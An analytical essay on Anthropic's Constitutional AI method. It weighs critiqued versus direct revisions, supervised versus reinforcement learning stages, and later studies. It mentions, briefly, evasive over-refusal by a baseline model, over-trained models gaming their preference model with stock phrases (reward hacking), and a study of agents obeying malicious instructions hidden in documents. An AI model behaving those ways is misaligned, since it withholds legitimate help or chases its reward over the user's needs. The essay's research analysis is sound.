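Many of the critiques were wrong, yet the revisions that followed them were less harmful than the original answers. One explanation is that the critiques contributed little to the improvement. Bai and colleagues tested this by having the software ask for a revision without first asking for a critique. A revision made this way is a direct revision, and one that follows a critique is a critiqued revision.

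If direct revisions are just as good, a developer can also save compute by not generating hundreds of thousands of critiques that never enter the training data.

### A clear benefit only for small models

Bai and colleagues had models of several sizes revise responses both with and without writing a critique first. They scored all the revisions with the harmlessness-only preference model. For small models, revisions written after a critique generally scored higher than direct revisions.

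The researchers describe the result for large models inconsistently. In the main text, they write that critiques made no noticeable difference. In the graph's caption, they write that revisions with and without critiques perform similarly, "though critiques are always slightly better". In the list of contributions near the start of the paper, they write that critiques improve harmlessness, without limiting the claim to any model size.

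The main text and the caption can both be right. If critiqued revisions led by 0.1 points, the preference model would predict that people prefer them 52.5% of the time, and hardly anyone reading samples would notice. The researchers give neither the size of the gap nor a margin of error in the text. A lead in every round is also weaker evidence than "always" suggests, because each revision starts from the one before it, so a small lead in the first round can persist through the other three. The preference model may also have missed a real difference, since such models are poor at telling two good answers apart. The safest reading is that critiques added little to the average score of the largest models, which is less than the paper's list of contributions claims.

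This experiment compares revisions, not models trained on them. Every SL-CAI model in the paper learned from critiqued revisions, so these results don't show whether a model trained on direct revisions would have been any more harmful.

Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they "may provide more transparency into the model's reasoning process". They add that such reasoning may help models uncover subtler harms. The similar scores with and without critiques weaken the transparency argument. A critique explains a revision only if the model would have written something different without it, and the scores suggest that the 52-billion-parameter model often didn't need one. Some critiques clearly did shape the text, such as the one about young children that led the model to delete its mention of the law. But a developer who reads a critique and its revision can't be sure that the critique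 led to the changes. The argument about subtle harms is plausible, but the researchers did not compare the two procedures on subtle and obvious harms separately.

### What the revision request already contains

The revision request already describes what is unacceptable, so revising without a critique is a smaller change than it may seem. In the wifi example, the revision request lists the same kinds of harmful content as the critique request. The researchers do not say whether the direct revisions used the same revision requests. If they did, skipping the critique removed the model's account of what was wrong with its answer but kept the criteria for judging it. A large model that can recognise instructions for theft may not need to describe the problem before replacing them.

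A smaller model might gain more from splitting revision into two steps, first identifying what is wrong and then fixing it. Bai and colleagues offer no explanation, but a similar pattern appears in mathematics. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had models write eight solutions to each problem, revise each solution over four rounds, and vote on the final answer. They ran this procedure with and without a written critique in each round. The table shows the share of correct answers on MATH500, a standard set of competition problems.

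| Procedure | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among eight solutions, no revision | 29.4% | 79.0% |
| Revision without critiques | 55.6% | 80.4% |
| Revision with critiques | 58.0% | 81.6% |

For the smaller model, most of the improvement came from reworking the solutions without any critique. Critiques added another 2.4 points for that model and 1.2 for the larger one. Averaged over all five test sets, critiques added about 3.8 points for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger. These averages are shaky because a single problem is worth 3.3 points on two of the sets, and the larger model gained more from critiques on a third. The results point in the same direction as Anthropic's but are only weak additional evidence.

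### Why OpenAI's small models did badly with critiques

Earlier in 2022, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI compared the same two procedures in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* and found what looks like the opposite result for small models. The task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as the plot or setting of a story. They fine-tuned five models of differing capability on human demonstrations of writing a summary, criticising it, judging whether a critique was helpful, revising with a critique, and revising without one.

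Revising, with or without a critique, improved the larger models' summaries but did little or nothing for the smaller models' summaries. In the main comparison, a model could keep its original summary if it rated the revision as worse. Without that option, small models were "exceptionally bad" at revising in response to critiques.

Among the larger models, revisions based on a critique beat direct revisions only when the researchers had the model write several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. That advantage may come from the extra computation, since the results were possibly better still when a model instead wrote eight direct revisions and kept the one it rated best. The researchers describe all of these results as somewhat noisy.

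Differences between tasks probably explain much of the disagreement about small models. In one of OpenAI's examples, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game. To revise the summary, the model has to add that fact and keep everything else accurate. When the answer is a plan for shoplifting, the model can discard it entirely and write a warning, so clumsy editing does far less damage.

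Another difference is that OpenAI's models had trained on human critiques of summaries, while Anthropic's model had only instructions and a few worked examples. "Small" may also mean different things in the two studies, because Saunders and colleagues ranked their models by how well they predicted the training data rather than by number of parameters.

The studies agree more closely about large models. When the model's first critique was always used, as in Anthropic's software, neither group found a clear advantage for critiques over asking for a revision alone.

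### How a later paper misread both results

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) write in *RL4F* that in both the OpenAI and Anthropic studies, the largest model did better with direct revisions than with revisions based on its own critiques. That is a defensible reading of OpenAI's results, but according to Anthropic's caption, revisions based on critiques did slightly better at every model size.

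They also cite both studies for the claim that models below roughly 50 billion parameters cannot understand a critique and act on it. OpenAI's results give this some support, but Anthropic's do not, because the smaller models were the ones that clearly benefited from critiques. Their summary of the Constitutional AI experiment is therefore wrong about both small and large models.

Their own experiments are more useful because they show that a bad critique can do serious harm. In one, a version of GPT-3 sorted lists of words alphabetically, then tried again after receiving feedback.

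| Feedback before the second attempt | Lists sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 63.7% |
| "Improve the answer." | 65.9% |
| The model's own critique | 21.6% |
| Critique from a small model trained to help GPT-3 | 66.1% |
| Correct critique | 75.9% |

A generic request for revision did almost as well as a critic trained for the task, while the model's own critiques cut its initial success rate by about two thirds. When a different version of GPT-3 wrote the critiques and revisions, the result was 58.6%, still below the first attempt. A false claim that one word is out of place can turn a correctly sorted list into an incorrect one. Correct critiques helped considerably, so the model could use good advice.

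### Separating the critic from the reviser

In most of these experiments, one model wrote both the critiques and the revisions, so it is hard to tell which skill was lacking. In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) had one model write an answer, a second criticise it, and a third, the refiner, revise it once. The researchers used Qwen3 models and varied the size of one at a time, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, while keeping the other two at 32 billion. The five tasks, none of which was about safety, were planning meetings, summarising news articles, solving logic puzzles, speeding up computer programs and filling in a missing sentence in a story.

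The critic's size mattered much less than the refiner's. The table shows the gap between the best and worst scores when only one of the two sizes changed, in each task's own units.

| Task | Gap across critic sizes | Gap across refiner sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting planning | 9.0 | 32.0 |
| News summaries | 8.0 | 23.4 |
| Logic puzzles | 3.9 | 13.4 |
| Faster programs | 4.0 | 50.0 |
| Missing sentence | 0.6 | 5.6 |

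One reason is that large and small critics gave misleading advice at similar rates. The researchers graded samples of critiques by hand and judged 70% of the 32-billion-parameter critic's comments on the logic puzzles to be free of misleading advice, compared with 64% for the 0.6-billion-parameter critic. The larger critic mainly found more errors, but the refiner did not always use these findings.

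Even so, adding the smallest critic raised average scores by 3.7 to 11.1 points, depending on the task. A strong refiner also benefited. When the refiner had 32 billion parameters and only the size of the answering model varied, the average gain ranged from 3.7 to 9.7 points. This is the strongest evidence here against dropping critiques, and it differs from Anthropic's finding for large models. The task may again explain the difference. A general instruction to remove harmful content describes the flaw in a plan for theft, but a model told only to improve a meeting plan still has to find which appointment is too short.

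Revision often made answers worse when the refiner was weak. In 12 of the 30 combinations of task and refiner size, the revised answers scored lower than the originals. All 12 involved refiners of 8 billion parameters or fewer revising answers from a 32-billion-parameter model. Anthropic's model revised its own answers, so we can't use that rate to estimate how often its revisions made them worse.

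Yang and colleagues examined 50 failures of the smallest refiner. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, but the refiner needlessly changed correct parts of the answer while trying to apply it. In the other 9, the refiner followed misleading advice. Given the same advice, the 32-billion-parameter refiner left the original solution intact.

Those 9 cases show that a large model can disregard a bad critique, but not how often it does. The researchers chose failures in which the large refiner did better than the small one, so the sample could not include cases where a bad critique misled both equally.

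In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, a study of open-ended writing, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) had one model revise the same answer using critiques from a smaller and a larger model. An AI judge rated the larger model's critiques higher when it read them alone, but they improved the revised text only slightly more. When the researchers instead gave the same critique to a smaller and a larger reviser, the larger one followed it more closely and improved the text more. They also point out that a capable model may improve an answer without following the feedback at all. A good revision is therefore weak evidence that the critique was useful.

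### Generic feedback and the trained model

A critique could help by identifying the mistake, or merely by prompting another attempt. Researchers can separate these effects by replacing the critique with a stock sentence. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (October 2026) includes this test and, unlike Anthropic's comparison, measures the model after training.

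In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a small "student" model learns mathematics from a larger "teacher". When the student gets a problem wrong, the teacher is given the correct answer and lists the errors in the student's solution, with a suggested fix for each. Given this feedback, the student keeps its solution through the paragraph with the last listed error and rewrites the rest. The teacher, also given the feedback, then scores each token of the rewrite. The student learns from the rewritten part without the feedback, much as SL-CAI learned from revisions without the critiques.

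The researchers trained versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter student model with different feedback and averaged each version's accuracy over six sets of mathematics problems. The generic feedback was only a statement that the student's solution contained errors and an instruction to check its reasoning and redo the solution.

| Feedback during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Critique and correct answer | 54.57% |
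| Critique only | 53.72% |
| Generic feedback | 53.11% |
| No rewriting (ordinary training by the teacher) | 50.18% |
| Correct answer only | 48.67% |

Generic feedback achieved two thirds of the full method's improvement over ordinary training. The fairest test of the critique's content is the comparison with the version that omits the correct answer, where the critique added only 0.6 points. Each version was trained only once, and the researchers consider differences below about 0.5 points comparable to random variation between runs.

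They repeated the comparison over three runs. The full method averaged 54.65% and generic feedback 52.87%, which makes the 1.8-point gap more credible, although the full method still included the correct answer. The gap also depended on how much text the student could write. The full method was ahead with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, but generic feedback was slightly ahead at about 16,000, with 50.86% against 50.32%.

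The generic version still used correct answers to select which solutions the student rewrote, and the teacher's critique to set where each rewrite began. The student was therefore told truthfully that it had made a mistake, and it resumed just after its last mistake. A developer without correct answers or a critic could not reproduce this set-up, so the small gap does not show that critiques are unnecessary.

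The worst result came from giving the student the correct answer with no explanation. The researchers suspect that the student wrote solutions that reached the given answer without fixing the reasoning, and learned to state answers rather than derive them. A revision with a correct final answer can therefore still be poor training data.

Other recent experiments give the content of a critique a larger role:

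- *CriticGEC* (2026) covers the correction of Chinese grammar. Critiques from a model trained for the task raised the main accuracy score from 19.0 to 46.4. An untrained critic made the corrections worse than having none. The message "Incorrect; please try again" led the model to find slightly more errors, but also to make many more unnecessary changes.
- *CriticGen* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to evaluate and rewrite answers. It improved 73.5% of them when its training included both the reasons for a judgement and suggestions for fixing the answer. Without the reasons the figure was 60.5%, and without the suggestions it was 61.6%.

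In both cases, specialised training had made the feedback more useful. Anthropic's critic had no such training, and in the grammar experiment an untrained critic did more harm than good.

### How a wrong critique can precede a good revision

The model that writes a revision sees the whole conversation. If x is the prompt, a the answer, c the critique and q the revision request, the model draws a critiqued revision r from

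p(r | x, a, c, q)

and a direct revision from

p(r | x, a, q).

A wrong critique changes which revisions the model is likely to write, but the prompt still contains the harmful answer and the instruction to remove harm. If those are enough to produce a good revision without a critique, a wrong critique can prevent one only if it makes the revision worse, rather than just failing to help.

The model may also recognise problems it does not mention in its critique. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models could tell good summaries from bad ones with how well the models could explain the flaws. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge they do not express in critiques. Such knowledge could still affect the revision.

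The same model can ignore one mistaken critique and follow another. In an example from Akyürek and colleagues, a critic objected that a summary failed to mention the killing of a character's friend. The story contained no killing, and GPT-3 returned the summary unchanged. In another example, the summary was about how a man felt about his life. The critic wrongly asked for a detail about a friend coming to dinner, and GPT-3 added it.

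When a model does follow a mistaken critique, the damage depends on the task. An exaggerated objection to a sorted list can make a correct answer wrong, but one to a harmful answer usually pushes the model further in the direction the developer wants. At worst, the revision becomes preachy or loses a useful fact, which barely changes a harmlessness score.

A critique that overlooks the harm is more dangerous. In Chacón Menke and Phan's experiment, most of the failed revisions by Gemma and Qwen came after critiques of this kind. A model that relies on such a critique has a reason to leave the harmful answer unchanged, whereas a direct request to remove harmful content gives it no such reason.

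## How good were the models trained on the revisions, before and after reinforcement learning?

Preference model scores measured the revisions themselves. To find out what a model learned from them, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare SL-CAI with other models in conversation. SL-CAI was less harmful but also less helpful than the helpful RLHF model, which had written all of SL-CAI's training answers. Reinforcement learning then turned SL-CAI into RL-CAI, the least harmful model in the paper. That second improvement is weak evidence about the revisions, because the reinforcement learning stage added an AI judge.

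### The human tests

Crowdworkers chose between two models' answers in live conversations, as in Anthropic's earlier Elo tests. The researchers collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, and used them to calculate Elo scores for 24 snapshots, or copies of models saved at different points in training. If the comparisons were spread evenly, each snapshot would appear in about 680 harmlessness comparisons, enough to estimate its win rate to within roughly 4 percentage points, or 26 Elo points near an even match. The true margin is probably wider, since choices within one conversation are not independent.

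In its previous tests, Anthropic had asked workers to choose the more harmless answer. For this paper, it hired different workers through the data-labelling company Surge AI and told them that if two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objection to one that evaded the question. The helpful RLHF model and the HH RLHF model scored much closer together on harmlessness than before. The researchers attributed this to the new instruction, which probably lowered the scores of the evasive HH RLHF model and raised those of the helpful one. The paper's harmlessness Elo scores therefore partly reflect how a model objects to a request, as well as how harmless its answers are.

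| SL-CAI compared with | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Higher | Higher |
| Helpful RLHF model | Lower | Higher |
| HH RLHF model | Lower | Lower |

The researchers plot the scores but do not state the size of these gaps in the text. According to a caption near the start of the paper, the supervised stage significantly improves "the initial model". If that means the pretrained model, both helpfulness and harmlessness improved, but if it means the helpful RLHF model, which wrote the initial answers, only harmlessness did.

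### Which comparison bears on the revisions?

SL-CAI's lead over the pretrained model is the least informative result. A pretrained model has not learned to act as an assistant, so training it on almost any reasonable set of example answers should make it more helpful. SL-CAI was trained on about 270,000 ordinary helpful answers as well as the revisions, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

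SL-CAI's loss to HH RLHF is a more useful yardstick. HH RLHF was trained by reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of human judgements of harm. The new instruction penalised evasiveness, HH RLHF's main fault, and should have favoured SL-CAI, which was trained on revisions that were rarely evasive. Even so, supervised training on these unverified revisions did not match the older method.

The helpful RLHF model is the right comparison for judging the revisions, because it wrote every answer SL-CAI was trained to imitate. Only the answers to red-team prompts were revised. If SL-CAI had learned only the RLHF model's usual behaviour, the two should have been about equally harmful. SL-CAI was less harmful, and the revisions are the obvious explanation.

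Part of the gap may exist because SL-CAI was also less helpful, and a model that is worse at following instructions may be worse at following harmful ones. The helpful RLHF model's own harmlessness score fell over the later stages of its training, and Bai and colleagues think this was because it became more willing to help with dangerous tasks, such as making anthrax. An earlier, less helpful snapshot would therefore have looked safer without any revisions. Lower helpfulness can't explain the whole gap, though, because the pretrained model was less helpful than SL-CAI and also more harmful.

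A fair test would compare SL-CAI with an equally helpful model. The researchers plot harmlessness against helpfulness for the reinforcement learning runs and conclude that RL-CAI is less harmful at a given level of helpfulness, but they draw no such conclusion about SL-CAI.

The drop in helpfulness is just as hard to attribute to one cause. The revisions could have taught SL-CAI to object too often, or the drop could have come from training SL-CAI by imitation, while the RLHF models were trained with reinforcement learning.

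### Controls that the experiment lacked

The researchers could have settled much of this by also fine-tuning the same pretrained model on the same prompts with the *unrevised* answers. Any difference between that model and SL-CAI would then have come from revising.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, ran this control for a different task, summarising Reddit posts. Their method is close to Anthropic's, except that people wrote the feedback. FeedME, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, wrote a summary of each post. An annotator described the summary's most important shortcoming, and FeedME wrote five revisions and selected the one it rated best. The researchers then fine-tuned the original GPT-3 on 5,000 of these revisions. As with SL-CAI, fine-tuning therefore started from a pretrained model rather than the model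 that had written the text. Human evaluators compared the fine-tuned model's summaries of 698 new posts with summaries written by people.

| Source of the summaries | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| FeedME, which wrote the first summaries and the revisions | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on FeedME's first summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on FeedME's revised summaries | 31.3% |

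Training GPT-3 to imitate FeedME's unrevised summaries (second row) accounts for 4.8 points of the 8.8-point gap between the first and last rows, and the revisions added the other 4.0. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the exact split is uncertain. With 100 examples instead of 5,000, training on revised and unrevised summaries worked equally well.

Most of SL-CAI's advantage over the helpful RLHF model probably came from the revisions rather than from imitation alone. Fine-tuning on thousands of summaries gives a model practice at a narrow task, even if the summaries are mediocre. There is no similar reason to expect a model to become safer by imitating Anthropic's unrevised answers, which were "typically quite harmful and toxic". Still, the summarisation result shows that a model can differ noticeably from the one that wrote its training data for reasons unrelated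 to revision, and the 2022 experiment could not measure this effect.

A second missing control is a model trained on direct revisions. The preference model gave similar scores to direct and critiqued revisions from large models, but without training a model on each, there is no way to tell whether small differences in the text would add up over hundreds of thousands of examples or disappear in training.

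The third is a model trained on revisions that had passed a check. The researchers could have removed every revision that a person or a scoring model judged harmful, then compared a model trained on the rest with one trained on a random selection of the same size. The sizes need to match because removing bad examples also leaves less data. This control bears most directly on whether unverified revisions are good enough, since we can't tell from SL-CAI's results alone how much better it might have been.

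Results from Scheurer and colleagues suggest that checking revisions can improve the text. Evaluators preferred the revision to the original summary 59.4% of the time when it was written without feedback, 63.9% when it was written with human feedback, and 69.1% when the model, FeedME, also picked the best of its five revisions. The model's selection raised the rate about as much as the human feedback did. The researchers trained only on the selected revisions, so they did not measure how much selection affected the final model.

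The check would also need to cover more than harm. Anthropic's preference models tended to reward evasive answers, so keeping only the revisions with the highest harmlessness scores might have brought back the stock refusals that Constitutional AI was meant to eliminate. Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, address this problem in models that use software tools. When a model fails a task, for example by obeying a malicious instruction hidden in a document, it proposes several corrected sequences of actions. They found these raw repairs "diverse and often noisy". Some were still unsafe, some were bare refusals, and others were invalid or incomplete.

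A program scores each repair on security, usefulness, avoidance of needless refusal, and valid use of the tools. It discards any repair that falls below a minimum on the last three, then drops any for which another repair is at least as good on every measure and better on one. The minimums prevent a blanket refusal from passing as a safe repair of a legitimate task. After two rounds of training, Qwen3-8B complied with 12.5% of harmful requests, down from 71.9%. That fall reflects supervised training and reinforcement learning as well as the filter, so it doesn't show how much the filter contributes on its own.

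### The four models without results

Comparing the models in the series SL-CAI-1 to SL-CAI-4 could have shown whether the later revisions were useful. Bai and colleagues describe the series in the section on how scores change with the number of revisions, but they report no results for it there or in the appendices.

Those results would have been valuable because the preference model scores for the later revisions are hard to interpret. If people had found SL-CAI-4 no less harmful than SL-CAI-1, three quarters of the revisions would have been unnecessary.

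Even so, comparing these models doesn't isolate the effect of the later revisions. Each model was trained on all the revisions up to its number, so SL-CAI-4 had four times as many as SL-CAI-1. If the helpful answers stayed the same, revisions made up about 40% of the data for SL-CAI-1, 57% for SL-CAI-2, 67% for SL-CAI-3 and 73% for SL-CAI-4. If SL-CAI-4 was safer, the reason might be only that its data contained more warnings relative to ordinary help. Training four models on equal numbers of revisions, each from a single round, would have separated the effect of the revisions' quality from that of their quantity.

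### How the reinforcement learning stage works

The second half of Constitutional AI follows the same steps as RLHF, except that an AI replaces the people who judge harm. SL-CAI generates two answers to a red-team prompt. A separate language model, the feedback model, then receives the conversation, one principle, and the two answers as options A and B, followed by "The answer is:". One such principle is to pick the answer more typical of someone wise, ethical, polite and friendly.

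The feedback model does not have to write anything. The software reads off the probabilities that it gives to A and to B as the next words, and converts them into a label

t = p(A) / [p(A) + p(B)].

If t is 0.73, the preference model learns to assign a 73% probability to A being the better answer, which corresponds to a 1-point lead for A. The label therefore records the feedback model's confidence. Bai and colleagues found that these graded labels worked much better than labels recording only the winner.

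The researchers produced one comparison for each of the 182,831 red-team prompts, drawing the principle for each at random from a new set of 16. They trained a single preference model on these and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then trained SL-CAI towards answers that this preference model scored highly, which produced RL-CAI. Human judgments of helpfulness therefore still played a large part in the training, and only the harm labels came from an AI.

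In a second version, the helpful RLHF model acted as the judge and reasoned step by step before choosing. Its reasoning usually settled on one option, so its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. The researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%, because models trained on the unlimited labels gave more extreme responses. With this limit, no single comparison taught the preference model to score two answers more than about 0.4 points apart.

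Reinforcement learning adds a way to mark an answer as bad, which the supervised stage lacked. The judge has compared harmful answers with less harmful ones, so the preference model can give a theft plan a low score. The judge also makes mistakes, but training can now make bad answers less likely.

### How harmful was RL-CAI?

Crowdworkers found RL-CAI significantly more harmless than SL-CAI and both RLHF models. The RL-CAI version trained with step-by-step judgements seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one without. Both RL-CAI versions were "virtually never evasive". When asked how to steal from a grocery store, the HH RLHF model replied "I'm sorry. I won't respond", whereas RL-CAI explained that theft is illegal and harms store employees, and suggested assistance programmes, a job or help from relatives.

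Some of RL-CAI's lead over HH RLHF comes from explaining itself better rather than causing less harm, because the new instruction counted against evasive models. HH RLHF's harmlessness Elo score fell late in training, and the researchers suspect this was because the model grew more evasive.

A second measure helps separate the two. In earlier red-teaming work by Ganguli and colleagues, workers rated from 0 to 4 how successful they were at getting a model to say something harmful. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to predict these ratings and used it to score the 52-billion-parameter models on 64 hand-picked prompts, with 256 answers to each prompt. By this measure, the helpful RLHF model became more harmful during training, while HH RLHF and both versions of RL-CAI became steadily less harmful.

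HH RLHF thus improved on the 0-to-4 scale while its Elo score declined. This supports the researchers' suspicion about evasiveness, since a refusal doesn't help an attacker and should get a low harm rating even if it is unsatisfying to read.

The scores on this scale are a model's predictions, and the researchers caution that the workers whose grades trained the model may have graded differently from one another. Sampling 256 answers per prompt gives a precise average for the 64 prompts, but it does not make those prompts more representative. The RL-CAI score curves start at SL-CAI, but the researchers do not discuss SL-CAI's score separately.

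### Stock phrases from over-training

Too much reinforcement learning made RL-CAI worse. Some over-trained versions were too harsh towards users, and some added the same comforting words, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their answers to red-team prompts. One answer correctly rejects the idea that white people are superior, then adds, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are."

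Bai and colleagues call this Goodharting, after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. If the preference model gives slightly higher scores to answers with kind words, reinforcement learning will train the model to add them whether or not they suit the question.

The researchers tried to fix this by rewriting some of the principles to discourage preachy or accusatory answers, drawing from many principles instead of one, and using the graded or limited labels. They judged that these changes made the answers better and more varied, but they give no measurements. Some stock phrasing remained. In the sample answers from the version with step-by-step judgements, "I'm here to support you" appears at least four times, including once in the answer to the would-be shoplifter.

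The phrases may have started with SL-CAI, which could have picked up the tone from revisions written under the friend-or-therapist principle. The researchers do not report how often SL-CAI used such language.

### Why RL-CAI's success can't be credited to the revisions

The reinforcement learning runs differed in both their starting model and their source of labels. The RLHF models started from a pretrained model and learned from human labels, while RL-CAI started from SL-CAI and learned about harm from AI labels.

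| Starting model | Human labels of harm | AI labels of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | HH RLHF | Not reported |
| SL-CAI | Not reported | RL-CAI |

HH RLHF and RL-CAI differ in both the starting model and the source of the labels, so comparing them can't show how much either contributed. Comparing SL-CAI with RL-CAI shows what reinforcement learning added, but not whether it needed to start from a model trained on the revisions. To measure what the revisions contributed, the researchers would have had to run the same reinforcement learning from another starting model. They kept the training prompts the same across all the runs, but that doesn't remove the difference in starting model.

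Even that experiment would have been slightly awkward to interpret, because SL-CAI also wrote the answer pairs that the AI judged. Replacing SL-CAI only as the starting model would leave its influence on the preference model, while replacing it in both roles would also change the labels.

Weng, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the two stages separately in *Think-Reflect-Revise*, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text. They first fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples. Each safety example contained a first answer, a reflection on that answer in light of a safety policy, and a revised answer. They then applied reinforcement learning, with rewards for safe answers. The table shows the share of safe responses across three kinds of attack, and for the hardest of them, which hides a harmful request in a mirrored image of text.

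| Training | Average of three attacks | Mirrored-image attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9% | 6.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 81.6% | 59.5% |
| Supervised only | 90.2% | 90.5% |
| Both | 98.9% | 97.0% |

Used alone, supervised training on revisions helped more than reinforcement learning, and it raised the final result by 17 points. But a model about ten times larger wrote the revisions, and the researchers checked them, discarding any example that was still unsafe after five attempts.

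Unlike SL-CAI, the trained model writes a first answer, reflects on it and revises it every time someone asks a question, and the user sees only the revision. Against the mirrored-image attack, fewer than 40% of its first answers were safe, compared with over 90% after reflection. Much of the safety came from the second attempt, which SL-CAI did not get. Weng and colleagues show that a supervised stage built on revisions can contribute a great deal to the final model, but they do not show that Anthropic's supervised stage did.

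A model's quality before reinforcement learning also doesn't reliably predict its quality afterwards. For *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters on mathematical reasoning, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. In one set of runs, scores after the supervised stage explained only 43% of the variation in the final scores. Repeating the supervised data more often gave one Qwen3 model much better scores before reinforcement learning but worse scores after it.

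Reinforcement learning may behave differently in mathematics, where correct answers are easy to check, than it does when a preference model scores responses for harm. Still, the finding is a reason not to infer the quality of the revisions from RL-CAI's results, or to assume that a safer SL-CAI would have led to a safer RL-CAI.

The size of the improvement from reinforcement learning may even reflect faults in the supervised data. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate answers from GPT-3.5, then trained them on the preferences of the stronger GPT-4. The second step often raised the models' win rate by more than 10 percentage points. But when the models imitated GPT-4's answers instead, supervised training alone did as well as the two-step training or better, and adding AI feedback brought no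 significant gain. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had mostly been making up for the lower quality of GPT-3.5's answers.

Their test measured general instruction-following, and the model that wrote Anthropic's revisions was not obviously weaker than the judge. A similar effect is still plausible. Nobody had selected the revisions for quality, so the model trained on them had plenty of room to improve with a judge's feedback. With better revisions, SL-CAI might have been closer to RL-CAI.

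### What the supervised stage was for

Bai and colleagues write that the main purpose of the supervised stage is to change the distribution of the model's responses "easily and flexibly", so that reinforcement learning needs less exploration and takes less time.

Exploration matters because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces. A model that almost always complies with a request for a burglary plan will rarely write a thoughtful objection for training to reinforce. Similarly, the judge can only prefer a good answer if the pair it compares contains one. Suppose a model gives a good answer with probability p, independently each time. A pair then contains no good answer with probability (1 − p)², exactly one with probability 2p(1 − p), and two with probability p².

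| Chance that an answer is good | Neither is good | One is good | Both are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.25% | 9.5% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 1% | 18% | 81% |

If a model has a 5% chance of giving a good answer, nine in ten comparisons are between two bad answers, and the preference model learns mostly which kind of bad answer is less harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues found this problem in Anthropic's human data when they sorted the preferred conversations. If the chance is 90%, most comparisons are between two good answers, which the preference model needs in order to learn finer distinctions.

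Imperfect revisions are good enough for this purpose if they make good answers common enough for the judge to identify and reinforcement learning to strengthen. A remaining minority of harmful answers matters less than it would in a finished model, because the next stage can reduce it. Shorter training might also make the model less likely to develop a habit of using stock phrases.

The argument is sound in principle, but the researchers report no run that tests it. They did not apply the same AI feedback to a pretrained model or to the helpful RLHF model, or compare how long each starting point takes to reach a given level of harmlessness. The helpful RLHF model might have explored well enough with a little prompting, since it could already write good revisions on request.

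OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) also follows supervised training with reinforcement learning, but it checks the supervised data first. The method trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Supervised training gives the model "a strong prior for safe reasoning", and reinforcement learning then improves its use of that reasoning. A reward model with access to the rules filters the examples for supervised training and later provides the signal for reinforcement learning.

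## Why can training on flawed revisions still improve a model?

Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the mixture of good and bad answers in its training data. If 10% of the revisions for some kind of request are harmful, the trained model should give harmful answers to such requests about 10% of the time. That is an improvement if it would otherwise have done so 60% of the time. Flawed revisions can therefore improve a model as long as they are better on average than the answers it would otherwise give.

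This follows from the training loss. Let m be the share of revisions that are harmful, and p the probability that the model gives a harmful answer. The part of the average loss that depends on p is

−[m log p + (1 − m) log(1 − p)],

which is lowest when p = m. Harmful revisions push p up, harmless ones push it down, and the two balance when the model's rate matches the rate in the data.

The effect of bad revisions also depends on which requests they affect. If revision fails at random on one request in ten, the model learns that a harmless answer is more likely for every kind of request, and a developer who samples at a low temperature may get answers that are safer overall than the training data. But if revision always fails on requests disguised as fiction, and only on those, the model learns to give harmful answers to them.

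### When revision removes more harm than it adds

Suppose that a share h of the original answers are harmful. Revision repairs a share f of those and spoils a share d of the good answers, making them harmful. The new share of harmful answers is

h(1 − f) + (1 − h)d.

The first term is the harm that revision fails to remove, and the second is the harm that it adds. Revision helps only if the harm removed, hf, exceeds the harm added, (1 − h)d. Rearranged, the condition is

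h > d / (f + d).

The table shows two invented cases, each with 1,000 answers. In both, the same reviser repairs 85% of harmful answers and spoils 3% of good ones.

| | Mostly harmful answers | Mostly good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful before revision | 600 (60%) | 20 (2%) |
| Harmful answers repaired | 510 | 17 |
| Good answers spoiled | 12 | 29.4 |
| Harmful after revision | 102 (10.2%) | 32.4 (3.24%) |

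Revision cuts harm by more than 80% in one case and raises it by more than 50% in the other. The break-even point is 0.03 / 0.88, or about 3.4%.

Anthropic's experiment was almost certainly far above its break-even point, because its first answers came from a model that usually complied with red-team prompts, so spoiled answers could hardly have reversed the result. If 60% of first answers were harmful (h) and revision fixed 85% of those (f), the share of harmful answers would fall to 49% even if revision made every harmless answer harmful. SL-CAI's lower harmfulness is therefore weak evidence that the revisions did little damage.

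Revising the answers to ordinary requests as well, where harm is presumably rare, could have added more harm than it removed.

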